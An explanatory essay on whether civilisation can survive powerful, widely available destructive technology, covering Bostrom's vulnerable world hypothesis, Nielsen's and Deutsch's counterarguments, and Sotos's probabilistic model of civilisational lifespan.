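# Can civilisation survive when destructive technology is powerful and widely held?

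## The question and its main terms

Whether a civilisation can survive its own technology is a central question in the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. The question arises because technology has made greater harm possible and has also made some kinds of harm easier, so that more people can cause them. These two trends need not go together. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive but few states have them, while many people can carry out a cyber attack, which does far less damage. The worry is what happens if both trends continue and at some point produce a technology that is both highly destructive and widely available.

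### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) gave an early statement of the problem in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine. He traced the danger to the size of the Earth. Since the eighteenth century, he argued, people had used faster machines and communications more to do larger things over a larger area than to finish things sooner, because human reaction times and habits hardly change. The world could absorb the strain as long as there was new territory to expand into and political units could grow along with the machinery. By the middle of the twentieth century it was running out of room, and he called the setting of technological progress "undersized and underorganized".

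This first became clear with weapons. Von Neumann thought even a minor nuclear invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been with the weapons of 1900. He also expected the crisis to deepen until 1980, but thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether war would follow. In the closing passage, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he pointed out that the species had come through similar tests before. He had no remedy and named only the qualities it would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

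Von Neumann was thinking of states. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about much smaller actors in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* magazine. Cost, complexity and scarce materials had kept nuclear weapons in the hands of large governments. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would have no such barrier, and his worst fear was that a lone scientist would make a virus that could wipe out humanity. He wanted scientists to refuse to work on technologies that could do such harm.

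In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the British cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) considered the extreme case, in which millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine. One person's irrationality, or even one person's mistake, would then be enough to cause catastrophe. He doubted that the world would reach that state, since it might be too unstable ever to arise. Well before then, though, he expected millions of people to have the power to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. A society that knew it could not prevent the next attack might then decay, even if no single attack was decisive.

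In his book *Our Final Century*, Rees also gave odds that our present civilisation will last to the end of the century. Tickell (2003), reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes them as "no better than 50-50". Tickell was not persuaded, because many earlier prophecies of doom had failed and he had more faith in human ingenuity, at least once people recognise a problem. The book's subtitle referred to a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival, which is a much stronger claim than the one in the text, since a civilisation can end while most of its members live on.

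Most later discussion of the question uses vocabulary that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He specified how bad an outcome he had in mind.

### Devastation, collapse and extinction

Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. By comparison with the economic threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

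The threshold is a stipulation, but he set it below extinction for a reason. He wanted to know what would be terrible enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures such as far more surveillance or a world government. Many people who dislike both would accept them to avoid a nuclear holocaust, even one with many survivors.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) starts from the dictionary definition of civilisation as an advanced state of cultural, organisational, social and technological development. Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, industry and institutions that sustain such a state. Whether devastation causes collapse depends on what the survivors can still do. A world that had lost 15 per cent of its people might or might not keep its power grids and governments. People may also rebuild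 after a collapse.

Extinction means that no human beings are left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore needs a separate argument for why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. The paper is about AI, but this holds for any cause.

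An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse qualifies only if nobody ever recovers from it. An existential catastrophe might involve no mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki include the case in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future while remaining alive and even prosperous.

"Potential" is hard to define because people disagree about what a good future contains. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that Bostrom's earlier definitions assume a particular ideal of technological progress. His typology counts a permanent technological plateau as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would equate the two.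 Their objection is much weaker against the devastation threshold, because people with very different hopes for the future can count deaths and lost output in the same way.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. As far as Bostrom can tell, no civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own invention, though inventions from elsewhere have destroyed some. The technology that let Europeans project armed power across the oceans was something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He attributes humanity's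 good record to luck rather than wise technology policy.

He admits that the picture is too simple in one respect. The colour of a ball drawn from an urn is a complete surprise, whereas researchers often have some idea where a line of work leads. So he gives the balls textures that offer clues to their colour. He also adds elastic bands that drag several balls out together. Finally, he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for gold, glory and citations, so one person's restraint has little effect on what comes out.

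The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its exact form it runs as follows: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of them present today:

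- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
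- Diverse motives. Individuals and states have a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. The semi-anarchic default condition also covers a lack of control within states. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. A society can survive this as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

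According to the hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely if technological development continues and the world order stays roughly as it is. Bostrom says explicitly that this does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The evidence probably cannot settle the question soon. The hypothesis sets no date, so no number of safe years could refute it, and a black ball that proved it might leave few people alive to learn from it. Evidence can still show what has happened with particular technologies and how close any of them has come to one of the patterns below.

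### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why.

| Type | Who does the damage | Why | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups from the apocalyptic residual | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, curiosity | A nuclear weapon that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Strong incentives, such as fear that a rival will strike first | A nuclear stand-off in which the side that strikes first survives almost unharmed |
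| Type-2b | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Small private gains, such as income or convenience | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
| Type-0 | Normally responsible users who intend no harm | Benefits that seem to outweigh the costs | A physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Type-1 differs from the two Type-2 cases in how unusual the motive has to be. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but in Type-1 so many people have the means that even a tiny fraction of them is too many. In Type-2a, only a handful of actors are able to launch a nuclear first strike, which would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to do so. The danger arises when the situation gives ordinary, self-interested leaders a reason to strike. In Type-2b the motive is more ordinary still, and no single actor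 could cause devastation alone.

Type-0 is about error, and the history behind it starts in 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously and ordered further calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and it did not ignite in the first nuclear test in 1945.

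Nine years later, in 1954, scientists miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, an early test of a thermonuclear bomb that used lithium. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, assuming that only lithium-6, one of lithium's two main isotopes, would take part in the reaction. Lithium-7 also took part and, according to Bostrom, contributed more energy than lithium-6. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

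Castle Bravo is evidence that able specialists can be wrong by more than their own margin of error when they create conditions nobody has seen before. It was not itself a Type-0 vulnerability, since it came nowhere near devastating civilisation. Type-0 also requires that the actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well, because they wrongly believed that doing so would do more good than harm. If the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had carried on for fear of a German bomb, rivalry would have been part of the cause, and Bostrom would class the case at least partly as Type-2a. His example of the physics experiment, listed in the table, fits Type-0 better. Analysts give the experiment a negligible chance of disaster, and Bostrom accepts their result, but he notes that a hidden flaw in the analysis is far more likely than the disaster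 itself.

### Four routes to stabilisation

Stabilising the world against a vulnerability means changing the world order enough to keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. Bostrom lists four ways to do this: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, and build effective global governance.

He sees little hope in a general halt to technology. It would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would dispute that claim about stagnation. He prefers a selective approach, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. This gains time, but it cannot solve the problem if destruction remains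 permanently easier than defence.

Changing people's motives works badly against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Suppose that a new weapon devastates civilisation if at least N people are willing to use it, and that nobody knows N. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude for N as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people averts disaster only if N lies between the new number and the old one, a band about 0.3 of an order of magnitude wide (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the possible values of N up to the old number span four orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent. Bostrom's own guess is 5 or 10 per cent. Changing motives is more promising against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where a friendlier attitude in two or three governments could make a large difference.

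That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom thinks only these could give general protection. Preventive policing addresses Type-1, but it would have to catch anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, which implies surveillance far beyond today's. It would do little about Type-2, because a state with perfect control of its own citizens can still attack its neighbour or refuse to sign a treaty. Those cases call for global governance. Neither policing nor governance would reliably prevent a Type-0 accident, because even well-coordinated actors would, by definition, still go ahead. Bostrom does not conclude that strengthening either would be desirable on balance, and he says almost nothing about the dangers because he thinks people already know them well.

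In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability can also close without a new world order if protection against the technology becomes affordable or people lose the ability to use it; if neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Two technologies of equal destructive power can therefore pose very different dangers, depending on how many actors have the capability, what reasons they have to use it, and whether defence or, failing that, recovery can keep up.

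## Bostrom's thought experiment of a nuclear weapon anyone could build

Bostrom illustrates the Type-1 vulnerability with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The real history began on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very difficult and expensive to produce, which is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one.

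Bostrom changes one fact, supposing that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and that Szilard realises this in 1933. Bostrom then asks what Szilard, or a government, could do about it.

### Why each response fails

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea eventually. He therefore has to persuade those most likely to have it to stop publishing. If he gives no reason, few of them will agree, but explaining himself would spread the secret. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The real Szilard also asked colleagues not to publish on chain reactions, but their papers could have revealed only the starting point of a vast industrial project, whereas in the thought experiment one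 sentence is enough to explain how to make the weapon. As physics advanced, any inventive science student could work it out. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes von Neumann, who thought that secrecy in science was always temporary, "lasting perhaps half a decade".

Suppose next that Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and that they convince President Roosevelt. Instead of starting the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, the government tries to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It cannot explain the ban to the courts or the public without giving the secret away. If it imposes the ban anyway, universities have to close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the government is so afraid of. Some will work it out and tell their friends to show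 off what they know. Others may publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's writer believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Meanwhile, scientists in other countries will make the discovery themselves.

Such a secret leaks even if each person who knows it is unlikely to reveal it. If 1,000 people know it, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that nobody reveals it that year is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1 per cent. Whoever reveals it need not be malicious. When people share the same goals but judge the risks differently, the person who thinks publication is safest decides for everyone. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's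 curse.

After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate the weapon's ingredients, but they could hardly eliminate metal. They could ban glassmaking and seize window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and some people would hide batteries and magnets before the police arrived. Enforcement would require paid informers, frequent raids on private homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possession.

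Such penalties would probably deter many extortionists and people who were merely curious, but not the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive weapon, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every culprit.

In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass under close surveillance. In the pessimistic one, states break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, until society is so reduced that nobody can build a bomb. The survivors would still remember how to make one. If they forgot, their descendants would rediscover it once they took up nuclear physics again.

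The story is convincing partly because Bostrom chose details that leave no way out. The ingredients are everywhere, the method can be explained in a sentence and there is no defence. Few real technologies meet all three conditions. Real nuclear weapons, for example, require fissile material, which is scarce. When even one condition is missing, the responses that fail in the thought experiment may work quite well.

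### Ease, destructiveness and large numbers

A less extreme technology can also create a Type-1 vulnerability. Whether it does depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does, and Bostrom varies the two in three scenarios.

In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is plainly a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. This may not be a civilisational vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive, though terrorism would become far more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years.

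In the nuclear cases, civilisation would be devastated only if many attacks succeeded, and the argument that many would succeed rests on the size of the population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He gives no figure for how many would succeed, but if 5 per cent did, 400 cities would be lost, without the attackers having to coordinate or even know of each other. To reach the devastation threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, those attacks would have to kill three million people each on average. A hydrogen bomb in a very large city might kill that many, but a device of a few kilotons would not, although the economic threshold could be crossed much sooner.

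If 8,000 people act independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of destroying a city, the number of destroyed cities will fall between about 360 and 440 about 19 times out of 20. The total varies little even though individual behaviour is unpredictable. Real attackers would not be independent. One explosion would attract imitators, but it would also prompt a crackdown and drive people out of cities. The result also depends heavily on the assumed fraction of people willing to attack. If it is one in a hundred million, the same calculation gives 80 people and four destroyed cities, which would be horrifying but far short of devastating civilisation.

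A single successful attempt is enough to cause bio-doom. If each group that tries has a 5 per cent chance of success, 14 groups make disaster more likely than not, and 59 groups raise its probability to 95 per cent. In the nuclear case, 59 groups with the same chance of success would be expected to destroy about three cities.

How many people would be willing to use such a weapon is an empirical question. Bostrom points to malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom while others act out of ideology or curiosity, but he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which sought nuclear and biological weapons, are more direct evidence. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) estimates how long a civilisation will survive from the same two quantities, the number of actors able to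 end it and the chance that each does so.

### Whether such a technology exists

The thought experiment shows what would happen if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Physicists now know that glass, metal and a battery will not produce one. The thought experiment gives no evidence about whether some other technology would be as destructive and as easy to make.

Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A kiloton of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including development. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion because the materials and knowledge were hard to get, but no general law guarantees that every comparably destructive process will have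 such a barrier.

Expert confidence is not much comfort either. William Leahy, a senior American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off" and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Bringing two inert lumps of metal together quickly does not sound like a way to destroy a city to someone who knows little nuclear physics.

Nielsen sets a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, beside Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach a set of capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He deliberately does not define it as the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he sees a range of positions between the two. As he words them, both can be true, because Bostrom's concerns devastation, which many people may survive, while Nielsen's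 concerns the end of civilisation. For example, a technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but very unlikely to do worse would fit both.

Nielsen thinks that most people who work on technology take a friendly world for granted, as he did for most of his life. He considers the assumption reasonable for the long period when even medium-scale destruction was very hard to cause, but the last hundred years have made him doubt it.

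Nielsen imagines a planet whose inhabitants live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium, each grain coated in a thin layer of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the grains through their coating, and the fire would then supply its own oxygen as it spread across the sands. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which they would find the fire trivially easy to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, not detailed calculations. Even if the details turned out to be wrong, the example would still make it hard to conclude that a world is safe because a danger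 seems far-fetched.

Nielsen argues that a catastrophe could be easy to cause deliberately even if it has never happened by chance. This answers a common objection that any truly easy catastrophe would already have occurred, leaving nobody here to discuss it. People have used that objection against "ice-nine", the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. But water molecules have so many possible arrangements that billions of years of random motion have produced only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understands water well could go straight to the troublesome arrangements. New weapons usually come from this kind of directed search.

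The argument from chance is much better when something close to the experiment has already happened in nature. Physicists used it to assess whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might create dangerous strange matter. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, which deliberately plays devil's advocate, questions how close the match is. For example, the lunar argument infers the behaviour of gold nuclei from that of iron nuclei, which may be a mistake. There is no comparable record for an assembly that never occurs in nature, such as a bomb.

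### Deutsch's objection that knowledge protects

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to expect a friendlier world. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* centres on the idea that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they know how. In John Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he goes further and says that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge". If so, restriction is itself dangerous, because a society that avoids untried ideas also gives up knowledge that might have saved it. One of his examples, according to Times Higher Education's review of the book, is Easter Island. Deutsch thinks the islanders' society collapsed mainly because it was unable to change, and he considers this a more fundamental cause than the usual explanation, that they destroyed their environment.

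The objection, in terms of Bostrom's urn, is that the balls can change one another's colour, because one technology can affect how dangerous another is. A cheap vaccine makes a pathogen less dangerous, and greater wealth allows a society to vaccinate everybody. A government that slows research will also delay some of these protections, often without knowing which. Faster research can shorten the wait for a defence. Suppose that a weapon arrives 20 years before the defence against it, and that each year in between carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Civilisation's chance of surviving until the defence arrives is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If all research ran twice as fast, the gap would shrink to ten years and the chance of survival would rise to 35 per cent.

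The best reply is that Deutsch's principle applies to weapons too. If physics permits an easy way to destroy cities, only ignorance protects us from it, and the growth of knowledge will remove that protection. The principle doesn't imply that we will find the defence first, or in time. The calculation above also assumes that a defence exists, but Bostrom notes that there may be none against nuclear explosions. In his scenario, hundreds of cities could be destroyed within a year or two, so halving a 20-year gap would save very little. Faster research would also create new dangers faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that technology can protect against global catastrophe, but still expects, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that a technology explosion will raise the annual risk significantly for many years.

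Deutsch's argument is strong against slowing science in general, which Bostrom does not want either, but much weaker against holding back a few lines of research whose dangers are already visible. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could need less energy and smaller plants. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also weaken the main barrier that keeps nuclear weapons from being as easy to build as they are in his thought experiment.

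### A map of dangerous technologies

Selective restraint requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random process and would regulate its products only once they have appeared. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies beforehand, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where each invention unlocks others, and mark the branches that threaten civilisation.

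Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. A mechanic does not know the full specification of every part, but understands well enough what the main groups of parts do and which are likely to fail. Ćirković thinks technology can be understood in this way because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain, usually from neighbouring technologies. He answers the objection that the space is far too complex by listing failed predictions, including Auguste Comte's that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars and Orville Wright's that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. He concedes that such cases do not prove a map possible, but he places the burden of proof on the sceptic.

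This is a weak answer, because a list of mistaken pessimists leaves out the pessimists who were right. The existing work he cites is also far from what he wants. One of his main examples is a method for choosing between forecasting techniques in the aerospace industry. Szilard's story is another reason for doubt. Anyone drawing such a map on the morning of 12 September 1933 would have consulted Rutherford, who would have told them there was nothing to worry about.

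Attackers could also read a good map, a problem Ćirković does not discuss. Nielsen compares the danger to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name is enough to summon it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman read it and worked out the design. Taylor had withheld the method but revealed that it existed and roughly what materials it needed. Fortunately, Zimmerman's design still needed plutonium.

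The mapmakers could limit access to the map or leave out the details. A warning about laser isotope separation would do little to help someone build a bomb, because a great deal of difficult engineering would remain. But if a weapon is easy to build once someone has the idea, even a vague entry might be enough to help them build it, and the mapmakers would be in Szilard's position. The chemists on Nielsen's planet could not mark fire as a danger until they understood how to start one.

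## Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts when many can end it

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos modelled how long a civilisation would last if many people each had the power to end it. He was thinking of engineered pathogens, but the model fits any technology that lets a single actor end civilisation. It most closely matches Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, where one success is enough.

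### The formula

Let E be the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each actor lets a year pass without disaster with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent of one another, civilisation survives for y years with probability

(1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which this equals one half. Because P is tiny, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP), where 0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2. The mean is longer, at 1/(EP), because a few civilisations happen to last a very long time.

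Suppose that 10,000 people (E) have the means to end civilisation and that each has a one in ten million chance per year (P) of using them successfully. EP is then 0.001, and the median survival time is about 700 years. Civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years and nearly a 10 per cent chance within a century. These figures depend only on the product of E and P, so a tenfold increase in the number of capable people cancels out a tenfold fall in P due to greater restraint.

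Sotos took his figure for E from PubMed, the American index of biomedical papers, where about 180,000 people had five or more papers on genetic techniques. With that many people, and P still at one in ten million, the median survival time is about 40 years. To bring it back to 700 years, P would have to be one in 180 million. Sotos's own medians ranged from decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

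Authorship is a weak proxy for the ability to end civilisation. Someone with five papers on genetic techniques may never have grown a virus, and a technician who grows viruses every day may have published nothing. Perhaps nobody can yet make a pathogen that would end civilisation, in which case E is zero today, however many authors PubMed lists. If the work needs several specialists, E depends on how many suitable teams could form. But better tools could one day let people who have never written a paper do the work. The count could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction, and the median would change by the same factor. P is no better known, although groups such as Aum Shinrikyo provide some evidence about it.

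Cooper had already made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He expected any species that becomes space-faring to use its computers almost immediately to work out its own genetic chemistry. He expected some individual then to design a pathogen that kills everyone. If such civilisations lasted 8,000 years on average, a constant rate of destruction would make EP one in 8,000, an eighth of its value in the worked example above. That difference is small, because nobody knows either E or P to within a factor of eight.

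### What happens when the assumptions change

Real attackers influence one another. If the 10,000 people belonged to 1,000 sects of ten, and the members of each sect always acted together, there would be only 1,000 independent chances of disaster each year, and the median lifespan would rise to about 7,000 years. It would rise because civilisation can end only once, so the other nine attackers in a sect add no further risk. Imitation after an attack would raise P, and a crackdown would lower it.

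The model also assumes that every successful trigger ends the civilisation. If P counts attempts, and only one attempt in ten works, the median lifespan is ten times as long. If P counts only successes, as in the worked example, it depends on vaccines, detectors and policing as well as people's state of mind, so a society can lower P without making anyone less hostile.

A collapse need not be final either. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years and allowed civilisations to recover after collapsing. The civilisations were technologically active for between about 38 and 100 per cent of their lifespans. Across the scenarios, the outcome depended most consistently on how fast a civilisation used up its resources and how much of its former level it regained after a collapse. The futures are invented,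 but the results show how much Sotos's model leaves out if people survive the catastrophe. If the pathogen kills everyone, recovery is impossible and his simpler model is the right one.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that E stays constant. If E starts at 10,000 and doubles every ten years while P stays at one in ten million, the median lifespan falls from about 700 years to 56. P would have to halve every decade to offset that growth.

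### Differences between people and uncertainty about the rate

Sotos allows that P may vary and says that variation can only lower survival. This is true of differences between actors, because the product of many survival chances with a given average is greatest when they are equal. Suppose that 9,999 of the 10,000 people are harmless and the last has a one in 1,000 chance per year of ending civilisation. The average is still one in ten million, but the chance of surviving the year falls from 99.90005 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The loss is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

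The effect reverses when the uncertainty is about a rate that everyone shares. Suppose EP is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. Civilisation has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years at the higher rate and a 90 per cent chance at the lower one, which averages to about 45 per cent. Averaging the rates first and putting 0.00505 into the formula gives only 0.6 per cent. A forecaster who uses a single best guess for EP will therefore be much too pessimistic about the distant future, because nearly all the chance of long survival comes from the possibility that the rate is low.

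After a century without catastrophe, survivors should lower the probability they give to the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. Their uncertainty about the rate does not make the world any safer, since the true rate is one or the other throughout.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same kind of uncertainty to whole populations of civilisations. It treats the fraction that survive a given threat as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the average is one half. With N independent threats, the chance that a civilisation survives them all is 2 to the power of −N, or about 3 per cent for five threats. A weakness of the model is that its result depends on how threats are counted. Splitting "engineered pathogens" into viruses and bacteria, for example, halves the estimated chance of survival, even though nothing new has been learned about either.

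### When survival can last

A constant hazard rate, however small, eventually ends every civilisation. A civilisation has any chance of lasting indefinitely only if the rate falls fast enough. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the exact condition. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), which is greater than zero only if X is finite.

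The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Each of the four civilisations below faces a 20 per cent risk in its first century.

| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 per cent | 11% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Falls to 10, 6.7, 5 per cent and so on (20 divided by the number of the century) | 54% | 22% | 0 |
| Stays at 20 per cent for two centuries, then 0.1 per cent | 63% | 24% | 0 |
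| Halves each century | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the second row the risk falls towards zero, but the civilisation still ends sooner or later because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. When the risk halves each century, the total risk is finite, and most of the danger is over within a few hundred years. The third row may be good enough for practical purposes, since a civilisation that reaches a risk of 0.1 per cent per century can expect to last about another 100,000 years.

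We have only weak evidence about which row describes our civilisation. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that past civilisations ended at a roughly constant rate, whatever their age, a pattern population biologists call Type II survivorship. This favours the top row if modern civilisation resembles them, but they were regional farming societies, and none could have destroyed the others with something made in a laboratory.

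In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez tested how much the choice of model affects estimates of the chance that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He fitted three structures for the hazard rate to forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, and the central estimates ran from about 1 per cent to about 49 per cent. Almost all of that spread came from the choice of structure, and it was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. The only rate he could base on observation was the one for natural threats such as asteroids. He concludes that a single figure for risk over such a long period mostly reflects its author's assumptions, a point that applies equally to Sotos's medians.

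### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that discover science, suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit its use or perish. He called this period the time of perils. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, has adopted the idea.

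Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed how much the value of reducing existential risk depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. If the risk instead drops to 0.1 per cent per century after two centuries, the same reduction is worth 16 centuries. If the drop comes after 20 centuries, the reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century, since humanity would probably not survive to see the safe period. Anyone who believes both that risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important must therefore also believe that the dangerous period will be short and the later risk very low.

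Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. People think present risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Something would have to stop risk from growing with the power of technology, and he finds the usual candidates inadequate.

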